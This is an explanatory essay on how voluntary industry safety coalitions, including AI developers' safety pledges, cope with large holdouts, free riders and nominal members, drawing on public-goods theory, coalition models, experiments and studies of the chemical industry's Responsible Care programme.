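# How industry safety coalitions cope with large holdouts and free riders

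## What is an industry safety coalition, and how can a firm undermine one?

An industry safety coalition is a group of firms that voluntarily agree on a shared standard, a shared service or a limit on their own conduct. Browser makers have agreed on how to read web page code, social media platforms on a common list of terrorist videos, and developers of advanced AI models on tests to run before a release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement, coalitions are usually better placed to deal with AI risks than single companies or countries, because the risks are global. But a coalition has no authority over a firm that declines to join, and sometimes that firm is one of the largest in its market. Its refusal may have no effect on the other firms, or it may make the agreement worthless to them.

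Suppose several video-sharing sites form a coalition, pooling a list of known terrorist videos and promising to check every upload against it. A site with a fifth of all uploads that declines to join is a holdout. A free rider uses the list but never adds a video to it and pays nothing towards running it. A nominal member signs the promise but never switches the check on. If the sites that do check handle 70 percent of all uploads, the coalition's coverage is 70 percent. If people who post such videos move to the holdout because the other sites now block them, that movement is leakage, and so is any audience or advertising revenue that moves with them.

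These roles overlap only in part. A holdout that runs a better check of its own may not be free-riding on anyone, and a free rider may sit on the coalition's board. Free riding also depends on whether the coalition can keep outsiders from benefiting from what it produces. Economists call something a public good when one party's use leaves no less for the others and nobody can shut anyone out. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of star-gazing, where less stray light at night improves the view for everyone, including people who did nothing to reduce it. The sites' list of videos is not quite a public good, because members can refuse to share it, but an internet with fewer terrorist videos is.

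Treaties offer well-documented real cases because, like industry coalitions, they bind only those who choose to join. The United States was a holdout from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and Barrett judged that without US participation the agreement would make no material difference to atmospheric concentrations of those gases. The euro countries are an example of nominal membership. They had a pact to restrain one another's budgets, but the system broke down when it was challenged in late 2003, because the threat to punish a member was not credible.

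Nominal membership is harder to spot when members write their own obligations, because a firm that can revise its commitments can do less each year without breaking them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, describes this arrangement at the leading AI laboratories, which design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks these address, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the text unilaterally.

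### Compatibility, information and restraint

Coalitions make three rather different products, and a firm that stays out damages each in its own way.

One aim of industry standards is compatibility, meaning that products work together. A firm usually wants to follow such a standard if the others do, so nobody has to police it. Barrett's example is the side of the road on which people drive. Gibraltar switched sides in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic with Spain, and Sweden switched in 1967 for the same reason. Neither needed a treaty with penalties. But an inferior standard can survive because everyone already uses it (some economists think the QWERTY keyboard is a case), and a party with a big enough home market may prefer to be incompatible. Europe and North America ended up with different television standards, which Barrett explains by a tradeoff: a separate standard brings a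 smaller market but also weaker competition. A dominant software firm can weigh the same tradeoff.

Another product is shared information, such as the list of videos, or a common record of security flaws or accidents. Information is easy to copy, and one member's use does not leave less for the others. Members are tempted to take without contributing, particularly when contributing means admitting to an embarrassing failure or giving a rival something useful. But the coalition can usually respond by cutting off a member who never contributes.

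Of the things a coalition can produce, restraint that requires members to give up revenue or speed causes the most trouble. Each firm would like the others to hold back while it carries on. Barrett describes the same problem with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer: a complete ban might leave every country better off, yet each might prefer that all the others ban the chemicals while it does not. Leakage makes this worse, because a country that cuts its pollution raises its own industry's costs and then loses production to countries that do not. Governments solved the ozone problem through the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated poorer countries for the cost of joining. Industry coalitions can seldom do either.

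*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the developers of frontier AI (models among the most capable of their time), describes safety among self-interested firms as a "classic free-rider problem". It finds that even purely altruistic firms would still face the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning firms each judge separately, with imperfect knowledge, whether a step is safe, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead rises with the number of firms.

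### Sums, weakest links and best shots

How much harm a holdout does also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules in 1983. Here *x* is a firm's contribution and *X* is the amount of safety that everyone gets. Under the sum rule, *X* is the total of all the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, written as *X* = min *x* in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original article. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution.

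Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares the rules to ways of defending a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work its builders put in, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will climb over the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

Now take three firms, two of which contribute 5 each while the third contributes nothing.

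| Rule | All three contribute 5 | Contributions of 5, 5 and 0 | Loss from the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 10 | a third |
| Weakest link | 5 | 0 | everything |
| Best shot | 5 | 5 | nothing |

The holdout behaves identically in every row. The video-sharing sites show how one refusal can be harmless and ruinous at once. Say that the contributions are thousands of videos added to the list, with no duplicates. The list then has 10,000 entries instead of 15,000, which is a pity but still a useful list. Say instead that the sites need a program that recognises edited copies of a video, and that any site may use the best one available. Then the holdout's absence costs nothing. But if the aim is that nobody should be able to find a given video anywhere, one site that leaves it up defeats the other two entirely. (In practice a video on an obscure site reaches fewer people than one on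 a famous site, so the real case lies somewhere between a sum and a weakest link. Varian too notes that many systems mix the rules.)

A holdout's size matters far more under the sum rule than under the weakest-link rule. Suppose three firms would have contributed 2, 2 and 11. Under the sum rule, the coalition loses 11 of 15 if the big firm stays out and only 2 of 15 if a small one does. Under the weakest-link rule, the result is zero if any one of them stays out. Coverage, which coalitions like to advertise, is therefore a fair measure of success when efforts add up, but a coalition with 95 percent coverage of a weakest-link problem may have achieved nothing.

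Firms are least tempted to free-ride where free riding does the most damage. Under the weakest-link rule, a firm that cuts its effort below the others' also lowers the result for itself, so it has good reason to match them. Under the best-shot rule, a firm loses nothing by doing nothing if someone else makes the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who contributed in turn and, as predicted, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

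That is mildly encouraging, but firms match low contributions as well as high ones. Varian's weakest-link model has a range of stable outcomes, from serious effort by everyone to no effort by anyone, and even in the best of them, nobody does more than the participant with the least to gain relative to its cost is willing to do. Once a firm settles on 0, the two firms that contribute 5 gain nothing from their effort and can be expected to stop. Under the sum rule, their effort still adds to the total. In Varian's extreme version of that case, the participant with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides, but the good is still produced. Varian also finds that when participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a sum system more reliable.

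Smallpox is strong evidence of how fragile a weakest-link effort can be, even when almost everyone wants it to succeed. Every country had to eliminate the disease, or none would be rid of it for good. Barrett, using an earlier history of the campaign, puts the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, against a one-time international cost of about $100 million, or $459 of benefit for each dollar. The campaign still nearly failed, as much from lack of money as from anything else, because countries gave very little beyond what the World Health Organization's members had voted to require.

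It is an open question which rule describes the danger from advanced AI, and two recent economic models use different ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk of a shared disaster depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is past a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. If the threshold is 4 and one firm pauses at 3 while its rival goes on to 8, the danger is the same as if both had gone to 8. Restraint is then a weakest-link good, meaning that one firm's pause adds no safety as long as its rival stays ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

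In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory adds its own share to the total hazard, so one firm's restraint can reduce the risk. Gan assumes, for illustration, three laboratories and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if all of them race. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would suit all three jointly, its rivals slow only partly, cutting the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule holding all three to that pace would reduce the risk to 6 percent. The laboratory that slows alone achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would.

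The percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can currently check. The disagreement about where the danger comes from is more useful. If it comes mainly from whichever model is most capable, a single large holdout can undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. If each developer runs a separate risk of an accident, caution by some developers still helps, whatever the others do.

### The histories and the AI pledges

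In three older cases, coalitions with different aims faced large firms that would not go along. Web standards were meant to ensure compatibility. Browser makers agreed on common rules for displaying pages, but the maker of the dominant browser at times followed its own. In advertising privacy, the aim was restraint, and companies that earned money from tracking people were asked to stop when a browser sent them a signal called Do Not Track. Databases of harmful content are meant to share information. Platforms exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist material and images of child abuse so that each can recognise copies.

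The AI bodies are much younger. Four leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry group for safety research and shared practice. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that several of the same companies have accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, negotiated after a meeting with King Charles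 III. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The older cases don't directly show what will happen to the AI pledges. There are only three, and they differ in the product, the market power of the holdout, the cost of compliance and the attitude of governments. When one coalition survives a holdout and another does not, we can't isolate which of these differences mattered. People also remember the coalitions that became famous, whether for success or failure, and forget those that never got far enough to have a name. Barrett compared peacekeeping, trade, disease and climate, and concluded that there are "no off-the-shelf cures" and that different problems need different institutions.

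The outcome of an older case is still a reasonable first guess about a newer one if both work by the same mechanism. An agreement on a common format for safety tests resembles a web standard, a shared record of AI incidents resembles the databases, and a promise to develop more slowly is closer to a promise to give up tracking. These are only guesses, partly because AI law is changing quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and that Congress is considering three serious bills, each of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. The law may soon require a firm that refused to join a voluntary pledge to do part of what the pledge asked.

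## What does economic theory predict when a large firm stays out?

If no law requires firms to join a coalition, a firm will join only if it gains more by joining than by letting the others do the work. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people or firms with a common interest will act on it together only if each has its own reason to take part or is forced to. Economists had long assumed that the common interest was enough. Olson's dictionary entry on the theory, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid his dues to the farmers' organisation, and his dues alone will almost never decide whether the tariff passes.

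Olson thought a group could escape this trap if it was small enough, or if it had "selective incentives", meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has done its share. If two firms gain equally from a measure, each gets half the benefit of whatever it does. With ten firms each gets a tenth, and with a million almost nothing. The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes the claim about group size, because a larger group also has more resources and more potential contributors, but this dispute hardly matters in an industry with only a handful of big firms.

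Olson also concluded that when the members of a group differ in how much they want something, the one that wants it most will provide some of it alone. The others automatically receive the same amount and have no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and saw it in military alliances, cartels and metropolitan areas. A large holdout is puzzling on this account, because the big firm should be doing the work while the small ones free ride.

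### How many firms join

Suppose an industry has *n* identical firms, and each can take a safety measure at a cost *c*. Each firm that does so gives every firm, itself included, a benefit *b*. A firm that acts alone loses money because *b* is less than *c*, but if all the firms act, each gains because *nb* is more than *c*. Now suppose *k* of the firms form a coalition and decide jointly whether to act. They will act if the benefit to each member, *kb*, is at least *c*, while the outsiders never act.

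Take ten firms, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5.

| Firms in the coalition | Does it act? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, members would lose 0.5 each | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | Yes | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | (none) |

A member deciding whether to leave compares its payoff with an outsider's payoff one row up. In a coalition of five, a member gets 1.5 but could get 4 by leaving, since the remaining four would carry on, so one member leaves. In a coalition of four, a member gets only 0.5, but it stays because the other three would stop if it left, and it would get nothing. No outsider wants to become the fifth member, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5.

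The argument works for any numbers that fit the assumptions. The stable coalition is the smallest *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*. In a larger coalition, a firm that leaves saves *c* and loses only *b*, but at the stable size its departure makes the coalition collapse. In the example, the ten firms get a total of 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

The coalition is large only when full cooperation would gain each firm little. If the cost is 8.5, nine of the ten firms join, but even full cooperation would give each firm just 1.5. If the cost is 1.5, only two firms join, although full cooperation would give each firm 8.5.

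This way of reasoning comes from the study of price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) modelled an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the others sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more than the members, because they enjoy the high price without cutting their output. The article quotes George Stigler's earlier remark that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, after allowing for how the move would change the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel exists whenever there is a finite number of identical firms. In their worked example it has exactly three members, however many more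 firms the industry has. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one firm's exit doesn't change the price.

A member therefore stays in because of the damage its own exit would do. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this idea to treaties, which no third party can enforce, and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource. Osmani and Tol point out that the theory cannot explain agreements with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol. But the simple model leaves out the trade restrictions and payments on which the Protocol relied.

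### A holdout with most of the market

Identical firms can't tell us much about a large holdout, so market share has to come in. The following illustration comes from no published model, and its numbers are invented. Let *s* be the coalition's coverage, measured here by market share. For each unit of its business, a member gains

V = B*s* − *c* − *d*(1 − *s*),

where B is the benefit at full coverage, *c* is the cost of complying and *d* measures the business that members lose to outsiders. With B = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 6, this comes to 16*s* − 8, so members break even when they hold half the market. If a firm with 20 percent stays out, the members still gain 4.8. If a firm with 60 percent stays out, V is −1.6, and they would do better to disband.

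Most of the harm comes from leakage. Without it (*d* = 0), members would break even at 20 percent coverage and would still gain 2 with the 60 percent firm outside. A safety measure that doesn't lose its users any customers can therefore survive a holdout that would make members abandon one that does.

With five firms of 20 percent each, the coalition behaves like the one in the table. Three firms join and gain 1.6. The two outsiders get 6 plus any business they pick up, and either of them would get only 4.8 by joining.

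If one firm has 60 percent of the market and two others have 20 percent each, the two small firms can't make a coalition work on their own. The big firm can, and it gains 1.6 by acting alone. The small firms then get at least 6 without contributing, but would get only 4.8 if they joined. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. It makes a large holdout puzzling again, because a big firm with the same costs and benefits as its rivals should be the last to refuse.

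The large firm may stay out because its costs are different. If the measure means giving up a practice that earns the firm most of its money, its cost might be 12 instead of 2. With a benefit of 10 when every firm joins, it would still lose 2, so appeals to the common interest won't persuade it to join.

Bargaining could also explain why a large firm stays out. The model predicts how many firms join but not which ones. Every firm would prefer to be outside, and a firm that publicly announces early that it won't join leaves the others to choose between acting without it and giving up. This may be easier for a firm with several products and ample funds than for its rivals. The tactic works only if the others can still break even on their own. Otherwise, the firm that refuses gains nothing either.

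### What can make a coalition larger

The simple model assumes that firms interact only once, that they don't pay each other, and that members get no exclusive benefits. Relaxing these assumptions changes the prediction, sometimes completely.

Firms that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating. In the ten-firm example, suppose all ten act on the understanding that if anyone stops, everyone stops for good. A firm that cheats gets 9 that year and nothing afterwards, instead of 6.5 every year. It does better by continuing to act as long as it values next year's money at more than about 28 percent of this year's, which is an easy condition to meet. If it can hide its cheating for four years, the threshold rises to about 73 percent. The weak point is the punishment. After one firm defects, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by carrying on, so they will be tempted to forgive,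 and the defector knows it. One of Barrett's two models is a repeated game that allows only punishments the parties would not want to renegotiate, and its predictions are no more optimistic than the other's.

Side payments can persuade a reluctant firm to join. When a fifth firm joins the coalition of four, it gives up 2.5 and the four members gain 1 each, so they could compensate it and keep 1.5. But each of the four would then do better to leave and collect 4, so the payment helps only if they have already committed to staying. Paying a large holdout can also make sense. In the market of three, if the firm with a cost of 12 joined, the two small firms would gain 8 per unit on 40 percent of the market, or 3.2, while it would lose 2 per unit on 60 percent, or 1.2. However, a firm that expects to be paid has a reason to hold out.

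Compensation can take forms other than cash. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers brokered deals between AI laboratories, in which they agree how to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance without an outside arbiter. When there are few laboratories, each can find partners and notice violations, but setting up and verifying each deal still takes resources.

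Olson's remedy is to reserve some benefits for members. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in several countries deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives, and professional associations offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance. In the ten-firm example, a firm loses 2.5 on balance by joining a coalition that would act anyway, so a members-only benefit worth more than that would bring in all ten. A database that only contributors may search could do this, as could a safety certificate that customers insist on. Olson adds that established groups can arrange such incentives more easily than new ones. A very large firm can often make its own substitute, though, so the remedy is probably weakest against the firm whose absence matters most.

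A minimum-participation rule works differently. The commitment binds nobody until enough firms have signed. If the ten firms write a threshold of ten into their agreement, each faces a choice between 6.5 with its signature and nothing without it, and all of them should sign. But suppose that nine sign and the tenth refuses. If the nine stick to the rule they get nothing, and if they waive it they get 5.5 each. A shrewd tenth firm will expect them to waive it. A high threshold also gives a veto to any firm that really would lose from the measure, such as the one with a cost of 12. A threshold set as a share of the market, at the members' break-even point, avoids some of this, because small firms can then refuse without wrecking anything. (A promise that an AI company may relax if its rivals do less is a looser relative of this rule.)

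Compatibility changes the game most, because only firms that adopt a shared format benefit from it. With the same numbers but no benefit to outsiders, a fourth firm gains 0.5 by adopting the format once three others have, a fifth gains 1.5, and the rest follow. If fewer than three have adopted it, no other firm will. The two stable outcomes are that everyone adopts or no one does, so free riding disappears, but firms can get stuck with no one adopting. In a 1985 article on standardisation, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that firms which all prefer a new standard, and know this about each other, will switch. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all wait for somebody else to start. A large firm can end the waiting, but it can also tip the market towards its own format.

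### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people reason as the theory supposes. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put students in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player got 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common pool, which gave every player 0.4 points for each point in it (0.65 in another version). Before choosing, players said whether they wanted to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if all of them voted for it.

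When each point contributed to the pool returned 0.4 points to every player, the theory predicted organisations of three. Each member would end up with about 23 points, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed, and the outsider would have 44. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have accepted this, but the actual players mostly didn't. Groups with exactly three volunteers set up the organisation 23 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for groups with four. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 included all four players. When the return was 0.65, the theory predicted organisations of two, but 90 of the 132 that formed included all four players.

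Players turned down deals that would have left them better off, apparently because they would rather have nothing than subsidise a free rider. This makes a minimum-participation rule more believable than the calculation above suggests, and a partial coalition more fragile than the theory predicts. At a return of 0.4 a point, groups that could form organisations contributed an average of 10.6 points a head, compared with 5.0 in groups that couldn't. At 0.65 a point, the figures were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that might be chance. People gave only 8.5 after a failed attempt to organise, which Kosfeld and colleagues take as weak evidence that failure discourages voluntary effort.

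A larger experiment came out closer to the gloomy prediction. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had 500 students play in groups of ten, for ten rounds that counted. In one version, members of a coalition had to contribute whatever was best for the members jointly. The theory predicted three members, and the average was 3.5. Contributions averaged 12.1, no better than the 12.3 in groups with no coalition at all. (The coalitions did pull ahead in the last five rounds, mainly because giving in the other groups had declined.)

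Another version asked only half as much of members, which in theory should have attracted up to six. It attracted an average of 3.2, and contributions fell to 8.5. Letting members choose the minimum contribution worked better. Each proposed one, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. Coalitions then averaged 5.1 members and contributions rose to 14.8, although larger coalitions demanded less of each member relative to what would have been best for the coalition. When all ten players had to take part in the same procedure, contributions reached 22.1.

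A coalition may therefore not gain members simply by lowering its standards. Letting members set the standard may attract more of them, but the standard may then slip. A newer experiment is somewhat encouraging. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues report that partnerships to split the costs of contributing formed regularly and raised contributions.

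The players in the two older experiments were students who earned between 10 and 25 euros on average. Company directors may well refuse to be exploited too, but they also answer to shareholders, who may prefer the 23 points to a refusal on principle. The players in each game were also all the same size, so neither experiment included anything like a firm with 60 percent of the market.

### Models of competing AI developers

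Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, were among the first to treat AI safety as a problem of this kind. They argue that if coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can get ahead by cutting its spending on safety, and its rivals then cut theirs to catch up. All of them end up in roughly the same positions with more dangerous products. Drug companies also hurry to market but don't behave like this, and the most plausible explanation they give is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive.

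Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if everyone defects, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that cheats. The last two correspond to *d* and to *c* − *b* in the models above. A large holdout mainly affects the fourth, because it increases the loss to companies that cooperate without it. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played once, in which the threat of future punishment no longer deters cheating. They wrote in 2019, and progress has since become rapid.

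Later work disagrees about whether restraint is possible without a government. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes conditions under which the only equilibrium of a single-round game is for everyone to accelerate, even though all would be better off if they all held back. It argues that AI development meets these conditions, partly because developers can copy software and run training in secret, but concedes that the outcome of formal race models depends on the parameters.

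In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the gain from racing is the difference between how fast profits grow when both race and how fast they grow when both keep pace with safety research. If those rates are 20 and 10 percent a year, joint restraint is better for the firms only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 10 percent a year. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can last, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. When the risk is high, only restraint can last. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and concern for anyone else would also make restraint easier. Because the model has only two firms, it cannot represent a coalition that continues without a holdout.

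Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. In that model of three laboratories, a month's delay is worthwhile for the industry as a whole if it cuts the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory deciding for itself would require a cut of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the commercial prize for being ahead. A pledge to slow down together would not hold, because every signatory would gain by speeding up again. Gan chose the size of the prize effect to make the model reproduce an assumed race, so it is not an independent finding. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the ratio drops from 33 to about 7, which is still enough to break the pledge.

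As Olson would expect, the cut that a laboratory demands rises with the number of competitors in the race, from 5.0 points with two to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals ease off a little if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway, but they speed up if it is small, which offsets some of the safety gained.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), analyses countries that may join or refuse a pause in AI development and can cheat in secret if they join. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one example, the agreement is sustainable until month 18.9. The same presumably applies to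 companies, so a firm content to stay in a coalition this year may have good reason to leave it next year, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

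## Do firms that join voluntary programmes behave better than firms that do not?

The models and experiments mostly assume that members keep their promises. The people who run real programmes often can't tell whether members do, because members report on themselves. Researchers have therefore compared members with non-members in industries where the government collects data on every large plant.

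Such comparisons are treacherous because firms choose whether to join. If clean firms join because membership costs them little, members will look better even if the programme is useless. If dirty firms join to borrow its good name, members will look worse even if it helps. The general problem is selection bias, and the second pattern, in which a programme attracts the firms it least wants, is adverse selection. (Anyone who compares AI companies that have signed safety pledges with those that haven't faces the same difficulty, with far fewer companies.)

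### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body for chemical makers, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

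Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which listed over 100 management practices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required a firm to keep reducing its waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm set its own targets, graded its own progress and reported the result to the association once a year.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the US government's public inventory of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

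Large, well-known firms that concentrated on chemicals were the most likely to join. Olson's theory would predict this, since the industry's reputation matters most to them. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join, as were firms in dirtier sectors. King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because a company could cite it after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

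Between 1990 and 1996, members improved slightly more slowly than comparable non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. Firms still improved more slowly as members, but the difference could have been chance, because this method relies only on the few firms that changed status. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not speeded its members up, and much less confident that it had slowed them down.

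The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1989 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of regulators and campaigners to firms outside it. If so, firms that stayed out were under more pressure to improve than firms that joined.

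*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and has a better way of handling selection. It uses an "instrument", something that pushes a firm into the programme but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. Because a company usually joins as a whole, the paper uses the circumstances of its other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, it has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant then joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. For the full sample, which includes firms with a single plant, the paper uses membership of the association before Responsible Care existed and the participation rate in the firm's part of the industry.

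Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions. The instrumental variables behind this estimate are open to doubt, because a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtier work to Louisiana, and the estimate would then count the move as an effect of Responsible Care.

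The size of the effect also changed between versions. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most of its calculations and a 7 to 9 percent rise in air pollution per employee in several others. None showed that members cut their pollution more than equivalent non-members.

The raw figures in the draft are much more favourable to the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 percent a year among participants and by 2.6 percent among non-participants. This advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar participants and non-participants.

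The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 percent. When they matched each member plant with a non-member about equally likely to join, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent on the same base.

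Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution pushes a firm to join but doesn't otherwise make its plants safer. That is a strong assumption, because a firm under such pressure may tighten its management generally. The smaller estimate is probably safer to rely on. Still, the programme plausibly did better on accidents than on emissions, because a firm pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine emissions.

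### Outside auditors and expulsion

The association changed the programme in the early 2000s. It replied to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an outside party. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise".

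The studies of certification are less encouraging. The rule changed for members on a known date and didn't change for anyone else, so researchers could compare how the two groups' records changed over the same years. This removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend that affects both. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both teams also accounted for firms' choice to join. Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect in noisy data,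 but the results are discouraging for anyone who hoped that auditors would make the programme effective.

The scope of the audits may explain why. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) describes the voluntary reviews that the association introduced in 1994. Reviewers confirmed that a company had, for example, a documented plan for responding to a transport accident, but they did not assess how well the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. If the compulsory certification took the same approach, a firm could pass every audit and pollute as much as before.

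An audit also achieves little if a firm can fail it without consequences. The chemical makers' association said it had never expelled a member, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to do better. The chemical distributors, who store and deliver the makers' products, had a stricter code. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing a review of their policies, and later nine more for refusing on-site audits. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because manufacturers were insisting on auditing them and one credible audit was less trouble than a separate one for each manufacturer.

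*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the less successful ones had none. Lenox and Nash offer this link as speculation, which is fair because four programmes can differ in many other ways. But it makes sense that a polluter would be less keen to join an association that might expel it.

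Expulsion is a weaker threat against a very large member, because the member knows that expelling it would hurt the association. A distributors' association can lose nine small companies without much damage, but an association that expels a firm with a fifth of the industry's output loses the firm's dues and coverage of that output, and turns a nominal member into a holdout.

### What a count of members hides

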